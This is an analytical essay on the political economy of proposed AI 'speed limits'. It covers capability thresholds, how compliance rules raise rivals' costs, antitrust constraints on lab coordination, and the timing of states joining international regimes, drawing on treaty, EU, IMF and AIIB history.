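Kaplan's main objection is that perplexity doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives his figures. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 scored 0.876 on log-perplexity, and its o3 scored 0.902, which is worse. But o3 scored higher on Anthropic's index of overall capability, 149 to 137. A limit of 0.89 would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan would add tests of finished models,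 checks on whether a model can evade monitoring, and resident outside auditors, among other things.

The choice of measure also favours some companies over others. A lab that is good at reinforcement learning could accept a limit on perplexity with little sacrifice, while a newcomer that relied on a bigger pretraining run could not. The test data matter too. OpenAI measured its models on its own internal code, which competitors do not have. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that scores also vary with the training data and with how a model divides text into pieces. Whoever picks the common test could therefore move a rival closer to the limit without changing the rival's model.

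### Who would vote, and what a later lab would inherit

The most likely body, for now, is the group that signed the White House accord. Altman linked the proposal to the standards that the group has promised to write. Suppose its six companies voted on the limits, with one vote each. Under a simple majority rule, four leading labs could declare the milestone reached based on a monitoring tool that only they had. If raising a limit took five votes, any two labs that had fallen behind could block an increase until they caught up. In either case, the labs could cite safety as their reason and might believe it.

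A lab that reached the frontier a year later would inherit the limit, the test and the milestone. The limit might help it catch up. If the leaders are a year ahead and wait at the limit for nine months, their lead in pretraining shrinks to three months. This depends on the kind of limit. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) floated a cap on how fast frontier capability may grow each year. If such a cap applied to each lab separately, a newcomer could never close the gap, because that would require improving faster than the leaders.

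The safeguards could put a lab that joins late at a disadvantage. Pachocki's milestone sounds like progress by the whole field, which a newcomer could use for free once someone had made it. But the principles of 30 November seem to call for proof that safeguards are in place each time a developer passes a threshold. The newcomer would then have to build or buy a monitoring system that the founders had designed around their own models, and its competitors might judge whether its safeguards were adequate.

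### How rules raise rivals' costs

The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman described in 1983 how a company can gain from a cost it also has to pay, if the cost hurts its rivals more. Safety rules can work this way if much of the expense is fixed. For example, a testing team costs roughly the same whether a developer has a thousand customers or a hundred million.

Suppose an incumbent earns $600 million a year alone in its market and $400 million if a newcomer enters. The newcomer expects to earn $30 million. A new rule costs each company $40 million a year.

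| Rule | Incumbent's profit | Does the newcomer enter? |
|---|---|---|
| None | $400 million | Yes |
| Applies to both | $560 million | No, it would lose $10 million |
| Applies to both, but exempts existing models and so halves the incumbent's cost | $580 million | No |
| Exempts the newcomer because it is small | $360 million | Yes |

The incumbent gains $160 million from a rule that costs it $40 million. If the threshold exempts the newcomer, the incumbent loses from the same rule, so it has good reason to care where the threshold is set. A threshold just below the next entrant's planned model covers the one company the incumbent is worried about while exempting hundreds of others.

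A threshold set just above the size of the smaller firms exempts them, but it can still protect the incumbent by discouraging them from growing. If training a larger model would earn a small developer an extra $25 million, but crossing the threshold would cost it $40 million, it will stay small. French labour law adds duties when a firm reaches 50 employees, and an unusually large number of French firms have 49.

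The AI Act has an exemption like the one in the third row. Models already on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, while a newcomer's first model must comply at once. The advantage is probably small, since few companies will still depend on a 2025 model in 2027. An exemption for existing models would be worth far more under a permanent cap, because a company could keep a model that nobody else could legally train.

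Some evidence comes from privacy law. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg found that websites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers just after the EU's data protection regulation took effect in 2018, and that concentration among those suppliers rose by 17%. Websites tended to drop the smaller ones. The number of suppliers they used recovered later that year, so the regulation did not exclude suppliers permanently.

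### What compliance costs

Direct figures on compliance costs for frontier developers are scarce. A 2021 study for the European Commission put the cost of setting up a quality management system under the planned AI Act at €193,000 to €330,000, plus about €71,000 a year to maintain it. That estimate was for products such as hiring software, and the rules for frontier models require more.

Even so, the cost of compliance can be compared with the cost of training. At $2 an hour for an Nvidia H100 chip running at 40% of its peak speed, 10²⁵ operations cost about $14 million and 10²⁶ cost about $140 million. The upper estimate for a quality system is less than 3% of the cost of the smaller run. If the true cost of compliance were ten times as high, it would be over a quarter of the cost of the smaller run but under 3% of the cost of the larger one. Salaries and failed experiments add a lot to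 the cost of a model, so compliance is a smaller share of the total than these figures suggest. Paperwork alone seems unlikely to keep out anyone who can afford a frontier model, though it could be a burden for a company training its first model near the threshold.

Delay could cost much more. OpenAI says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026 "at a real competitive cost". Anthropic put off pretraining new frontier models for six weeks, according to InfoCom. A start-up that spends $10 million a week and has no revenue would lose $60 million in a six-week pause, while an incumbent could keep selling its existing models.

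### If newcomers can ignore the limits

Incumbents have a legitimate reason to want newcomers covered, because a lab that slows down alone loses ground to those that don't, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes. Finke estimates the American lead over China at about seven months. If American labs paused for a year and a Chinese lab kept going at the same pace, the Chinese lab would finish five months ahead, and the most dangerous work would have moved to a lab outside the agreement.

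A company that wants safety and a company that wants to hurt its rivals may ask for the same rule. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), by OpenAI's head of global affairs, called for mandatory national requirements based on capability. These would bind even a small firm if its model were very capable, which is sensible if the model is dangerous but also convenient for OpenAI if the firm is a competitor. *The “Safety” Cartel* (aicentral) warns that a company that helps set a safety threshold gains influence over when a rival's model can clear it.

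The membership terms an incumbent will accept are better evidence of its motives than its statements are. A company mainly worried about safety should accept fees that rise with revenue, free access to the required tests, and limits that cover its own existing models. It should also let someone else judge whether a newcomer has passed the tests. These terms cost incumbents money without weakening the limits, so it would be hard to justify refusing them on safety grounds.

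### What competition law allows

American developers cannot simply meet and vote on a limit, because the Sherman Act bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the American law firm Holland & Knight, explains that courts use two tests. They automatically condemn a bare agreement to restrict output, whatever its purpose. If a restriction is part of a legitimate collaboration, they weigh its benefits against the harm to competition. A promise to slow down together risks being condemned under the first test. Joint safety research is much safer if each lab then sets its own pace. Existing exemptions for joint research give only partial protection.

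Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a coordinated slowdown on 12 September 2026, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four subscribers filed a proposed class action (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They argue that the companies made an illegal agreement that lowers the value of what subscribers pay for. They do not object to a lab slowing down on its own.

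Competition lawyers disagree about how strong such a case is. In Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge says that the labs trapped themselves by talking about slowing down rather than about developing safety protocols together. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and are lawful. According to the article, European carmakers paid about a billion dollars in fines after they worked together on emissions technology and agreed not to do better than the law required. An agreement on safety can therefore be illegal if it stops companies from exceeding the legal minimum.

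Older cases protect newcomers more directly. The Associated Press, a news agency owned by newspapers, once let a member object when a local competitor applied. The applicant then needed a majority vote of the members and had to pay a fee, about $1.4 million for a new morning paper in New York. The Supreme Court struck down these rules in 1945. If companies needed to belong to an AI body to do business, courts would probably also strike down a rule that let OpenAI veto its next competitor, even though states may lawfully use such vetoes in treaties.

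The Supreme Court has also ruled on incumbents who packed a vote. In 1980 American makers of steel electrical conduit recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote an influential safety code, so that they could vote to keep plastic conduit out of it. The proposal to approve plastic lost by 394 votes to 390. In 1988 the court held that the manufacturers could not claim immunity from antitrust law.

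Asking a legislature for the same result is generally lawful. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the subscribers suing the labs accept this. The law therefore gives incumbents a reason to prefer public rules, which newcomers must obey, to private agreements, which they can ignore. Amodei has asked the government to mediate between the labs or at least permit their talks. An antitrust exemption could come with conditions, such as open admission and an independent body to set the limits. Without such conditions, it would let the current leaders negotiate terms that later entrants had no part in.

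### Open-weight developers and foreign firms

Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* asks whether developers of open-weight models would accept a shared cap. OpenAI wants international standards to cover these developers, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*, but they would find the first milestone especially hard to meet. A developer can monitor a model that runs on its own servers, but once anyone can download the model, the developer cannot monitor it, withdraw it, or stop a user from training it past the limit. A milestone that required continuous monitoring would therefore amount to a ban on releasing the weights of more capable models.

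Free distribution also helps many latecomers win users from better-known companies. They would give up their main commercial advantage under a rule written largely by companies that sell access to closed models. Some might accept this in exchange for computing power or access to the leaders' safety tools, but nobody has publicly offered such a deal.

A second obstacle is that many of the strongest open-weight developers are Chinese. Amodei's plan, as Holland & Knight describe it, starts with companies in democratic countries and brings in other governments only at the last stage. Chinese developers would then be asked to accept limits that their American competitors had already negotiated. They have little reason to hurry, since they can catch up while the leaders wait at a limit. In September 2026, the hosts and guests of ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* discussed whether China would slow down too,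 and described Zhipu and Moonshot as still developing models.

Governments can also obstruct a company willing to join. Eight months after Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments, the United States put it on a trade blacklist that restricts American exports to it. An American lab that wanted to share safety techniques with Zhipu would now have to consider export law as well as competition law.

A regime could instead recognise the similar promises that Chinese companies have already made at home, so that those companies would not have to sign a foreign document. But neither those promises nor the Seoul commitments set a common limit on capability, so the companies would still have to negotiate one, probably with their governments involved.

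## When an applicant gains by joining early or by waiting

Chinese developers may get better terms by joining later, because they can catch up while American labs wait at a limit. A state that expects its AI industry to grow faces a similar choice. Joining early lets it help write the rules and get the benefits of membership sooner, but if it waits, it may have more to offer when it applies and can ask for more in return.

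### A rising state's choice

Suppose a regime gives each member a voting share equal to its share of the world's AI capability on the day it joins, and never changes it. A state has 5% of that capability now and will have 15% in two years. Membership is worth *b* a year to the state apart from any influence, and each percentage point of the votes is worth *v* a year. Over ten years it gets

- 10 × (*b* + 5*v*) = 10*b* + 50*v* if it joins now
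- 8 × (*b* + 15*v*) = 8*b* + 120*v* if it waits two years.

The state loses 2*b* in benefits by waiting but gains 70*v* in influence, so it should wait if *b* is below 35*v*. If *b* is 10*v*, for example, joining now is worth 150*v* and waiting is worth 200*v*.

The longer the terms last, the more a rising state gains by waiting. If they last 20 years, it should wait if *b* is below 85*v*. If they last three years, it should never wait, because one year with 15% of the votes is worth no more than three years with 5%. Founders who make voting shares permanent to protect themselves therefore give rising states a strong reason to stay out for now. That reason is weaker for an impatient government. With ten-year terms, a government that values each year's benefits 10% less than the previous year's should wait only if *b* is below about 19*v*.

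Recalculating the shares can remove the advantage of waiting altogether, as the table shows.

| When the regime recalculates shares | Joining now | Waiting two years | When waiting is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 10*b* + 50*v* | 8*b* + 120*v* | If *b* is below 35*v* |
| Once, after five years | 10*b* + 100*v* | 8*b* + 120*v* | If *b* is below 10*v* |
| Once, after three years | 10*b* + 120*v* | 8*b* + 120*v* | Never |
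| Every year | 10*b* + 130*v* | 8*b* + 120*v* | Never |

Intelsat recalculated its shares every year after 1973, so a country whose traffic was growing had no reason to delay. This might not be true of an AI regime, because joining could stop a state from growing. If members may not train models above a certain size, a state that joins with a 5% share may never reach 15%, and recalculation will not help it. The state could then do better by staying out until it had grown. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues makes it harder to grow outside the regime by having parties refuse to sell AI chips to non-parties.

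The example also leaves out the value of helping to write the first rules. If that is a one-time benefit of *r*, the state should wait only if 70*v* is more than 2*b* + *r*. If *b* is 10*v*, it would join now if *r* were above 50*v*.

It also assumes that the regime will still admit the state in two years. If a refused applicant gets nothing, a 25% chance of refusal is enough to cancel the advantage of waiting when *b* is 10*v*, and an 11% chance is enough when *b* is 20*v*. Where every member can veto an applicant, as under the Council of Europe convention, the chance of refusal tends to rise as the regime grows. But incumbents would find it hard to refuse a state with 15% of the world's capability if the regime could not work without it, so the threat of refusal is more believable against states the incumbents don't need.

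### Promises that are hard to believe

Incumbents could ask the state to join now with 5% of the votes and promise to raise its share later. Once it had joined, they would have to give up some of their own votes to keep the promise. With *b* at 10*v*, the state should accept only if it thinks they are more than 62.5% likely to keep it. The United States kept a similar promise to renegotiate Intelsat's terms, but it still needed other countries to accept ground stations.

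A rising state also has trouble making credible promises. Political scientists have studied this problem mainly to explain war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asked why states fight when they could agree on a settlement and avoid the damage of war. One of his answers was that they may be unable to commit to keeping the settlement.

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) describes how this happens when power is shifting. The currently stronger side could use its strength to lock in a good outcome. To prevent that, the weaker side has to promise it at least as much in future. But once the weaker side has become stronger, it will want to break the promise, and it will do so if the shift is large and fast enough. The currently stronger side foresees this and acts while it can. As Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains,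 both sides would prefer a guarantee of restraint to a war but know that the guarantee would be worthless.

The same logic applies to admitting a rising state to an AI regime. Suppose the incumbents and the state can together produce benefits worth 100 a year for ten years. If the incumbents shut the state out for good, perhaps by cutting off its supply of chips, they would get 70 a year and the state would get 10. Both sides would be better off if the incumbents got 75 and the state got 25. But after two years the state will be strong enough to insist on half. Even if the incumbents took everything until then, they would get 2 × 100 + 8 × 50 = 600, compared with 700 from shutting the state out.

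A smaller or slower shift would make a deal possible. If the state could later insist on only 35 a year, the incumbents could get up to 720 by admitting it. If it took five years to become strong enough to insist on half, they could get up to 750.

Powell finds the same mechanism where states bargain over something that will affect their future bargaining power. Votes in a regime are an example, and founders have no easy way to allocate them. Permanent voting shares reassure incumbents but encourage a rising state to wait. Recalculating the shares every year removes its reason to wait, but incumbents can then foresee how many votes they will lose, which gives them a reason to keep the rising state out.

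One compromise is to recalculate the shares every year but cap them. If no newcomer could hold more than 10% of the votes, the state in the first example would get 10*b* + 90*v* by joining now and 8*b* + 80*v* by waiting, so it should join now. The incumbents would also know the largest share of the votes they could lose to it. But a state with 15% of the world's capability might not accept 10% of the votes for long.

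Shutting a state out of an AI regime is much milder than attacking it. But the forum essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that the commitment problem creates a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence. That risk would be greatest if governments expected the first state with superintelligence to dominate the others permanently, since no later bargain could then reverse the loss.

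### The United States and the Chemical Weapons Convention

In 1997 the United States had to decide whether to join the Chemical Weapons Convention before or after it entered into force. The convention, signed in 1993, bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. It was due to enter into force 180 days after the 65th ratification. Hungary provided that ratification on 31 October 1996, which set the date at 29 April 1997. Disarmament Diplomacy's *Chemical Weapons Convention to enter into force in April 1997* (1996) records that the United States and Russia were the only states that openly possessed chemical weapons, and that neither had ratified.

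Within days, a State Department spokesman warned that if the United States ratified late, it would have to accept decisions made without it. Secretary of State Madeleine Albright was more specific on 18 April, saying that Americans would be unable to inspect other countries and that the United States would have no place on the governing board, the Executive Council (Disarmament Diplomacy, *US Ratifies CWC*, 1997). Senator Jack Reed repeated both arguments in the Senate five days later (Congressional Record, 1997).

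Opponents replied that there was no hurry. In *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, written for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, Spring (1997) called the deadline artificial and correctly pointed out that the United States could ratify later. But the date followed from the treaty and Hungary's ratification, and the Clinton administration had not invented it.

Some senators wanted the United States to wait for other countries before joining the Chemical Weapons Convention. One proposed condition would have delayed ratification until Russia had ratified, and another until China, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea and Syria had all done so. According to Leklem's *Senate Gives Advice and Consent; U.S. Becomes Original CWC Party*, the Senate removed both conditions and approved the treaty by 74 to 26 on 24 April. President Clinton completed the ratification the next day, four days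 before the treaty took effect. Twelve more states, including China and South Korea, then ratified in time to be among the 87 original parties.

Exclusion from the Council and the inspectorate was not the only argument for acting in time, since the treaty also restricts trade in certain chemicals with states outside it. Senator John Kerry told the Senate that staying out would cost American companies about $600 million a year in sales, an estimate he said many in the industry accepted (Congressional Record). Trent Lott, the Senate majority leader, announced his support only after Clinton promised in writing that he would be prepared to withdraw from the treaty if other countries abused certain articles. Nobody can tell how many votes the fear of exclusion changed.

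Russia missed the date, so it attended the first conference in May 1997 as a signatory that had not ratified, as did Pakistan and Iran. The three states asked for the right to speak in all the conference's meetings but did not get it, although China apparently supported them. Kelle (1997), in *Setting Up the Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons*, reports that the United States, which had joined with four days to spare, led the members who wanted a visible distinction between themselves and outsiders.

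The conference made more than 75 decisions, but most had come from a preparatory commission where the signatories had negotiated for four years. Another 24 issues were still open when it ended, and members agreed to give signatories a reasonable chance to express their views on them.

Russia ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in November 1997, about six months late. In December, the members elected Russia, Iran and Pakistan to the Executive Council for two-year terms starting in May 1998, according to the *Report of the Organisation on the Implementation of the Convention* (1998) by the OPCW, the body that runs the treaty. Russia therefore missed one year on the Council. The wait was short because the convention's *Article VIII* gave 20 of the first 41 members one-year terms, which soon opened seats to states that had joined late.

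The United States could probably have won a seat in the same way, so Albright's warning about the governing board exaggerated the danger. Her warning about inspectors was more accurate, because under the treaty only citizens of member states can be inspectors, though Americans could have applied once their country had joined. Russia does not seem to have been holding out for better terms either, since its parliament cited cost as the reason for the delay.

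### The Paris Agreement's double threshold

The Chemical Weapons Convention could take effect without the countries that had the most chemical weapons, which put pressure on them to join quickly. The Paris Agreement on climate change, adopted in December 2015, gave the largest emitters more control over when it took effect. It needed ratification by at least 55 parties to the UN's climate convention that together accounted for at least 55% of global emissions.

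Under the second condition, any group of countries with more than 45% of emissions could stop the agreement from starting. The United States and China together counted for 38% for this purpose, according to Yeo (2016), in *Paris Agreement on climate change to ‘enter into force’*, so they could not block it alone. But if both had stayed out, either Russia, with 8%, or the EU countries, with 12%, could have stopped it by staying out too.

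The largest emitters used their influence to bring the Paris Agreement into force sooner. The United States and China ratified together on 3 September 2016. India followed on 2 October, and the EU rushed through its approval that week. The agreement entered into force on 4 November, less than a year after its adoption and four days before the US presidential election. Donald Trump had promised to leave the agreement, but its exit rules prevented a new president from completing a withdrawal for four years.

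The emissions shares raised the same problem as fixed voting shares. The table in *Information provided in accordance with paragraph 104 of decision 1/CP.21*, from the UN's climate body (UNFCCC), used the latest figures each country had reported by the day the agreement was adopted. Some dated from 2000. China's were from 2005 and gave it 20% of emissions, although Yeo cites an estimate of 27% for 2014. China therefore had less influence over when the agreement took effect than its real emissions would have given it.

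The agreement took effect so quickly that many countries had not yet joined when its detailed rules were still unfinished, and only parties could adopt those rules. The UN's climate lawyers had foreseen this. In April 2016, the UNFCCC's *Entry into force of the Paris Agreement* suggested that the parties open their first meeting and then suspend it, so that more countries could ratify and take part in the decisions. TWN, an advocacy group that followed the talks, reported that many governments, rich and poor, wanted late ratifiers to still have a say.

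The parties suspended the meeting and adopted most of the rules only in December 2018, so a country that ratified in 2017 lost very little by being late. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, the first members went ahead without the latecomers. The value of joining early depends heavily on whether the first members wait for latecomers, which an applicant usually cannot know in advance.

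The choice of threshold would matter even more for an AI treaty, because AI capability is concentrated in so few countries. If a treaty needed ratification by states with 55% of the world's AI computing power, the United States could probably stop it from taking effect and could ask for concessions before ratifying. A simple count of ratifications, such as the five that the Council of Europe convention needs, takes away that power. But it puts pressure on a leading state only if that state would lose something by staying out. The chemical treaty had trade restrictions for this purpose, while the Council of Europe convention has none.

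### Agreeing before anyone knows who will lead

Some people argue that governments should settle the rules for AI now, because agreeing will be much harder once one of them is clearly ahead. This is a version of the general case for choosing rules while members are uncertain about their future positions. Suppose two governments are equally likely to win a race for a decisive lead in AI. The winner would get benefits worth 80 and the loser nothing, so each can expect 40 on average. If they agreed to share the technology, each would get 45. Both should accept that agreement before the race is decided, but afterwards the winner would refuse because it would lose 35 by sharing.

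The usual reply is that states will not bind themselves until they can see what is at stake. In the same example, suppose the agreement also requires inspections that reduce each side's payoff by 2. A government that is sure AI will be this important gains 5 from sharing and loses 2 from inspections, so it signs. A government that puts the chance at only 30%, and expects no benefit from sharing otherwise, expects an average gain of 1.5 from sharing. This is less than the 2 it would lose, so it refuses. By the time it is convinced, the other side may be too far ahead to want an agreement.

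The history of chemical weapons supports this reply. States banned the use of poison gas in 1925, after it had killed or injured more than a million soldiers in the First World War. Talks on a wider ban resumed in 1968 but made little progress until the 1980s, and Kerry told the Senate that Iraq's gas attacks on Iran and its own Kurdish population helped push negotiators to finish. By then the United States had already decided to destroy its stockpile, so joining the treaty required it to give up little that it wanted to keep. Governments had more than half a century to learn from experience with chemical weapons, but they may not have that long with AI.

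The 1982 seabed mining rules show how an early agreement can go wrong, since governments later had to rewrite them. Nobody had mined the deep seabed commercially, but it was already fairly clear which countries had the technology. Countries can know who is likely to lead long before they know how much the prize is worth, and agreement is hardest during that period. In AI, there is real uncertainty about the winner mainly between the United States and China, and among the top few developers.

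An early agreement also has to last until the winner is known. In the example, the winning government has promised to share and would gain 35 by breaking that promise. Signing early does not solve this commitment problem, which Powell described. The agreement is more likely to last if it puts something out of the winner's reach in advance. MacAskill's proposal to divide an encrypted model among the founders is one attempt to do this.

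Governments unsure about the stakes could agree now on limits that apply only if AI reaches a stated level of capability. The government that puts the chance of that at 30% would then pay for inspections only if they were needed. Its average gain would be 0.3 × (5 − 2) = 0.9, so it should sign. The inspections would have to begin before either side had pulled far ahead, and both sides would have to accept the same test for whether AI had reached the stated level. OpenAI and Anthropic, which both say they want common limits, already disagree about how to measure capability.

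## Revision of terms, withdrawal and rival organisations

A member that has outgrown the terms on which it joined can press for better ones, leave, or help set up a rival body. Its choice depends largely on whether others can block better terms.

### How the European Union changed its votes

The European Union (EU) has revised its voting terms several times, usually when new members were about to join. In early 1994 its twelve members had 76 votes in the Council of Ministers, and 23 could block a proposal. Austria, Finland, Norway and Sweden were expected to bring the total to 90. Keeping the same proportion meant raising the blocking minority to 27. Britain and Spain, which together held 18 votes, resisted the change. With a threshold of 23, they needed one ally the size of Portugal to block a proposal. With a threshold of 27, they would need another large state or two medium-sized ones.

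Both camps could claim to be preserving the existing rule. John Hume, an opposition MP, told the British prime minister that 23 votes out of the old total and 27 out of the new one were both 30%. Major (1994), in *Mr Major’s Commons Statement on Qualified Majority Voting*, replied that a blocking minority had represented 30% of the population when Britain joined and would now represent over 40%. Large states had fewer votes per head than small ones, so share of votes and share of population had diverged.

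Foreign ministers settled the dispute that March at Ioannina in Greece, agreeing that the blocking minority would rise to 27 votes. But under the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision concerning the taking of decisions by qualified majority* (1994), if opponents had 23 to 26 votes, the Council had to do all it could, within a reasonable time, to find a solution that 68 votes would support. Norway then stayed out, so the blocking minority became 26 and the special procedure applied at 23 to 25, as European Sources Online's *The reform treaty* records. According to European Voice, Britain had little support from other members. Britain and Spain won a right to delay decisions and a promise to review the whole system in 1996, when the new members would take part.

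The members did not agree on new votes until they met at Nice in December 2000, where they also set the votes of twelve countries that had not yet joined. According to the UK Parliament's *Nice Council*, Britain, France, Germany and Italy went from 10 votes to 29, and Spain from 8 to 27, out of a planned total of 345. In a union of 27, Britain would have 8.4% of the votes, compared with about 7.5% on the old scale.

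Germany wanted more votes than France because it had about a third more people, and France insisted on equality. They ended up with equal votes and a population check, under which any member could ask whether the states in favour represented at least 62% of the EU's people. Moberg (2007), a Swedish official who had attended some of the negotiations, explains in *Is the double majority really double?* that this gave Germany more power to block without making it so visible.

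Poland, which joined in 2004, received 27 votes at Nice, 93% of Germany's total, though it had only 46% of Germany's population. The large members soon tried to change this. In 2003 a convention on the EU's future proposed a "double majority", under which a proposal would pass if more than half the states, with 60% of the population, supported it. Spain and Poland blocked the plan that December. Spain then changed government, and in June 2004 Poland reluctantly accepted a version that required 55% of states and 65% of the population. A year later, French and Dutch voters rejected the treaty that contained it.

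Poland reopened the question in 2007. Many of its leaders saw the generous Nice votes as compensation for poor terms of entry, according to Real Instituto Elcano's *Poland and voting in the Council*. They suggested basing votes on the square root of population. This belongs to a family of formulas in which a state's weight is proportional to

populationʰ

If *h* is 0, every state has the same weight. If it is 0.5, weights are proportional to the square root of population, and if it is 1, they are proportional to population. Moberg pointed out that governments could then negotiate over *h* and the decision threshold instead of 27 separate weights.

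| Share of the total weight | Nice votes | Square root | Population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 8.4% | 9.6% | 16.7% |
| Poland | 7.8% | 6.7% | 7.7% |
| Belgium | 3.5% | 3.5% | 2.1% |
| Luxembourg | 1.2% | 0.6% | 0.1% |

Poland's own share hardly differs between Nice and the population rule. It objected because Germany's share would double.

Poland did not get the square-root voting rule. The Lisbon Treaty, in force from 2009, adopted the double majority instead, but members put off its start until November 2014 at Poland's request, as Europa.ba reports. Until March 2017 any member could still ask for a vote under the Nice weights, according to CVCE. Those weights therefore remained available for almost 13 years after governments first agreed to replace them. A newcomer with a veto over treaty changes can use it to protect favourable terms, just as a founder can.

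Accounts differ on which states gained from the change. Europa.ba says it gave smaller nations more weight, while Poptcheva and Devaney (2014) note the view that the earlier rules protected small and medium-sized states better. Moberg's figures support the second view. A small state counts as much as a large one towards the required 55% of states, but he found that this condition would hardly ever decide a vote, because a group with 65% of the population nearly always includes enough states. A further condition limits the largest members by requiring at least four states to block a proposal. A proposal opposed by only three states therefore passes whatever their population (Council of the European Union, *Qualified majority*).

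The population formula lets voting weights change without a negotiation, as the other members' weights did when Britain left in 2020 with about 13% of the EU's people. But the formula also made admission decisions more consequential. Moberg expected that Turkey, if it joined, would soon be the largest member and so have the most weight. Population suits such a formula because it changes slowly and all members measure it the same way, which is not true of AI capability.

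### The International Monetary Fund's delayed reform

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments that are short of foreign currency, gives each member a quota that determines how much it pays in, roughly how much it can borrow, and most of its votes. A formula based mainly on the size and openness of each economy guides the quotas, but governments negotiate the final figures. Any change to the quotas needs 85% of the votes.

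The United States has accepted a fall in its share of IMF votes, from about a third when the fund began to about 16.5% now. A change needs 85% of the votes and no other country has more than 15%, so only the United States can block one alone. It kept this veto because the members raised the threshold from 80% to 85% in 1978, as the American share was falling towards 20%.

In December 2010 IMF members agreed to double the quotas and shift about six percentage points of quota share to emerging economies. China's voting share would rise from 3.8% to 6.1%. Members hoped to finish by October 2012, and most governments accepted the reform, but the US Congress did not approve it until December 2015. It took effect the next month. The United States had little to lose, since its voting share fell by only about 0.2 points and it kept its veto. The Obama administration supported the reform, while many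 Republicans objected to its cost or wanted concessions on unrelated matters. Politicians in a country with a veto can thus use it as leverage in domestic disputes.

A fuller revision would threaten the veto. China produces about 17% of the world's output at market prices. If the IMF gave it enough new votes to hold 17% of the total and left everyone else's votes unchanged, the total would grow by about 13% and the American share would drop to 14.6%. In December 2023 the members agreed to raise all quotas by 50%, which left their shares as they were.

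### A new bank in Beijing

China proposed the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB) in October 2013, a year after the IMF reform had been due. It offered founding status to countries that applied by its March 2015 deadline. The United States urged its allies to stay out, but Britain applied on 12 March, and France, Germany and Italry followed within days. The bank had 57 founders and opened on 16 January 2016, ten days before the IMF reform took effect.

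Applicants that met the deadline could help negotiate the bank's charter, and each founder received 600 extra votes. A share costs $100,000 and carries one vote, so a country would have to buy $60 million of shares to get the same number of votes. The bonus mattered little to Germany, which subscribed about $4.5 billion, but a lot to the Maldives, which subscribed $7.2 million.

China's own protection comes from the voting threshold for major decisions. Amending the charter, raising more capital or electing the president requires two-thirds of the members, holding three-quarters of the votes. China began with 26.06% of the votes, just enough to block these decisions in the new bank, the same kind of power the United States has in the IMF. The founders also left few shares unsold. If 53 newcomers had bought all of them, China would still have had about 25.5% of the votes, and it can veto the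 creation of more shares.

Many commentators blamed Congress for the AIIB, and the dates fit. Other evidence fits less well:

- A Chinese think tank had floated the idea of such a bank in 2009, before governments agreed the IMF reform.
- The AIIB lends for roads, power and ports, so its nearest competitors are the World Bank and the Asian Development Bank. China's share had already risen at the World Bank.
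- China had nearly $4 trillion in foreign reserves and a construction industry looking for work abroad.
- Britain and Germany had no grievance about their IMF quotas, yet they joined.

The emergency currency fund that Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa agreed at a summit in July 2014 is a fairer test of whether blocked reform leads to rival organisations because, unlike the AIIB, it does the same job as the IMF. The five countries' leaders also complained about the stalled IMF reform at that summit. But a member can draw only 30% of its allowance unless it also has an IMF programme, and no member has ever drawn on the fund. Blocked reform therefore explains this fund better than it explains the other rivals, but the fund has mattered least. The delay probably made the AIIB easier to justify and helped it win sympathy, but China had enough other reasons to create it.

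### Leaving, and agreeing when to stop

Setting up a bank requires money and partners, but a state may be able to leave a treaty just by giving written notice. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Japan agreed to limit its battleships to three-fifths of what the United States and Britain were each allowed. By the 1930s it wanted equality, and they refused. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave. Under the treaty's terms, one member's notice ended the treaty for all five members two years later.

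Exit terms will matter at least as much in AI, because governments may change their minds about its risks faster than they did about battleships. Finke surveyed arms control and environmental treaties and found none that states exactly what must happen for the whole treaty to end. Most cover members that want to leave before the treaty has achieved its aim. Finke wants an AI agreement to include "relaxation conditions". As these were met, members would raise the limit on training computation in steps. Finke judges possible conditions by four standards.

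| Condition for raising the limit | Tracks the real risk | Easy to verify | Leaves states in control | Has worked before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A joint global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
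| Enough progress on safety | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

Progress on safety would be the best condition for tracking risk, but nobody yet knows how to specify it. Finke therefore recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation works out the conditions. If the parties cannot accept its proposal by then, they can extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A member could withdraw on four months' notice if extraordinary events justified it. This notice period is short, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in an earlier study, but Finke worries that an outsider could build a competitive data centre in about the same time.

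The plan leaves open how many parties must agree to an extension. In Finke's example, China and the NATO states sign, making 33 parties. If all 33 had to agree to an extension, and each independently did so with probability 0.98, the agreement would be extended only 51% of the time. Finke suggests that a chosen group of signatories could decide instead. A later member would then want to know whether it could join that group.

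### What review and sunset clauses do for newcomers

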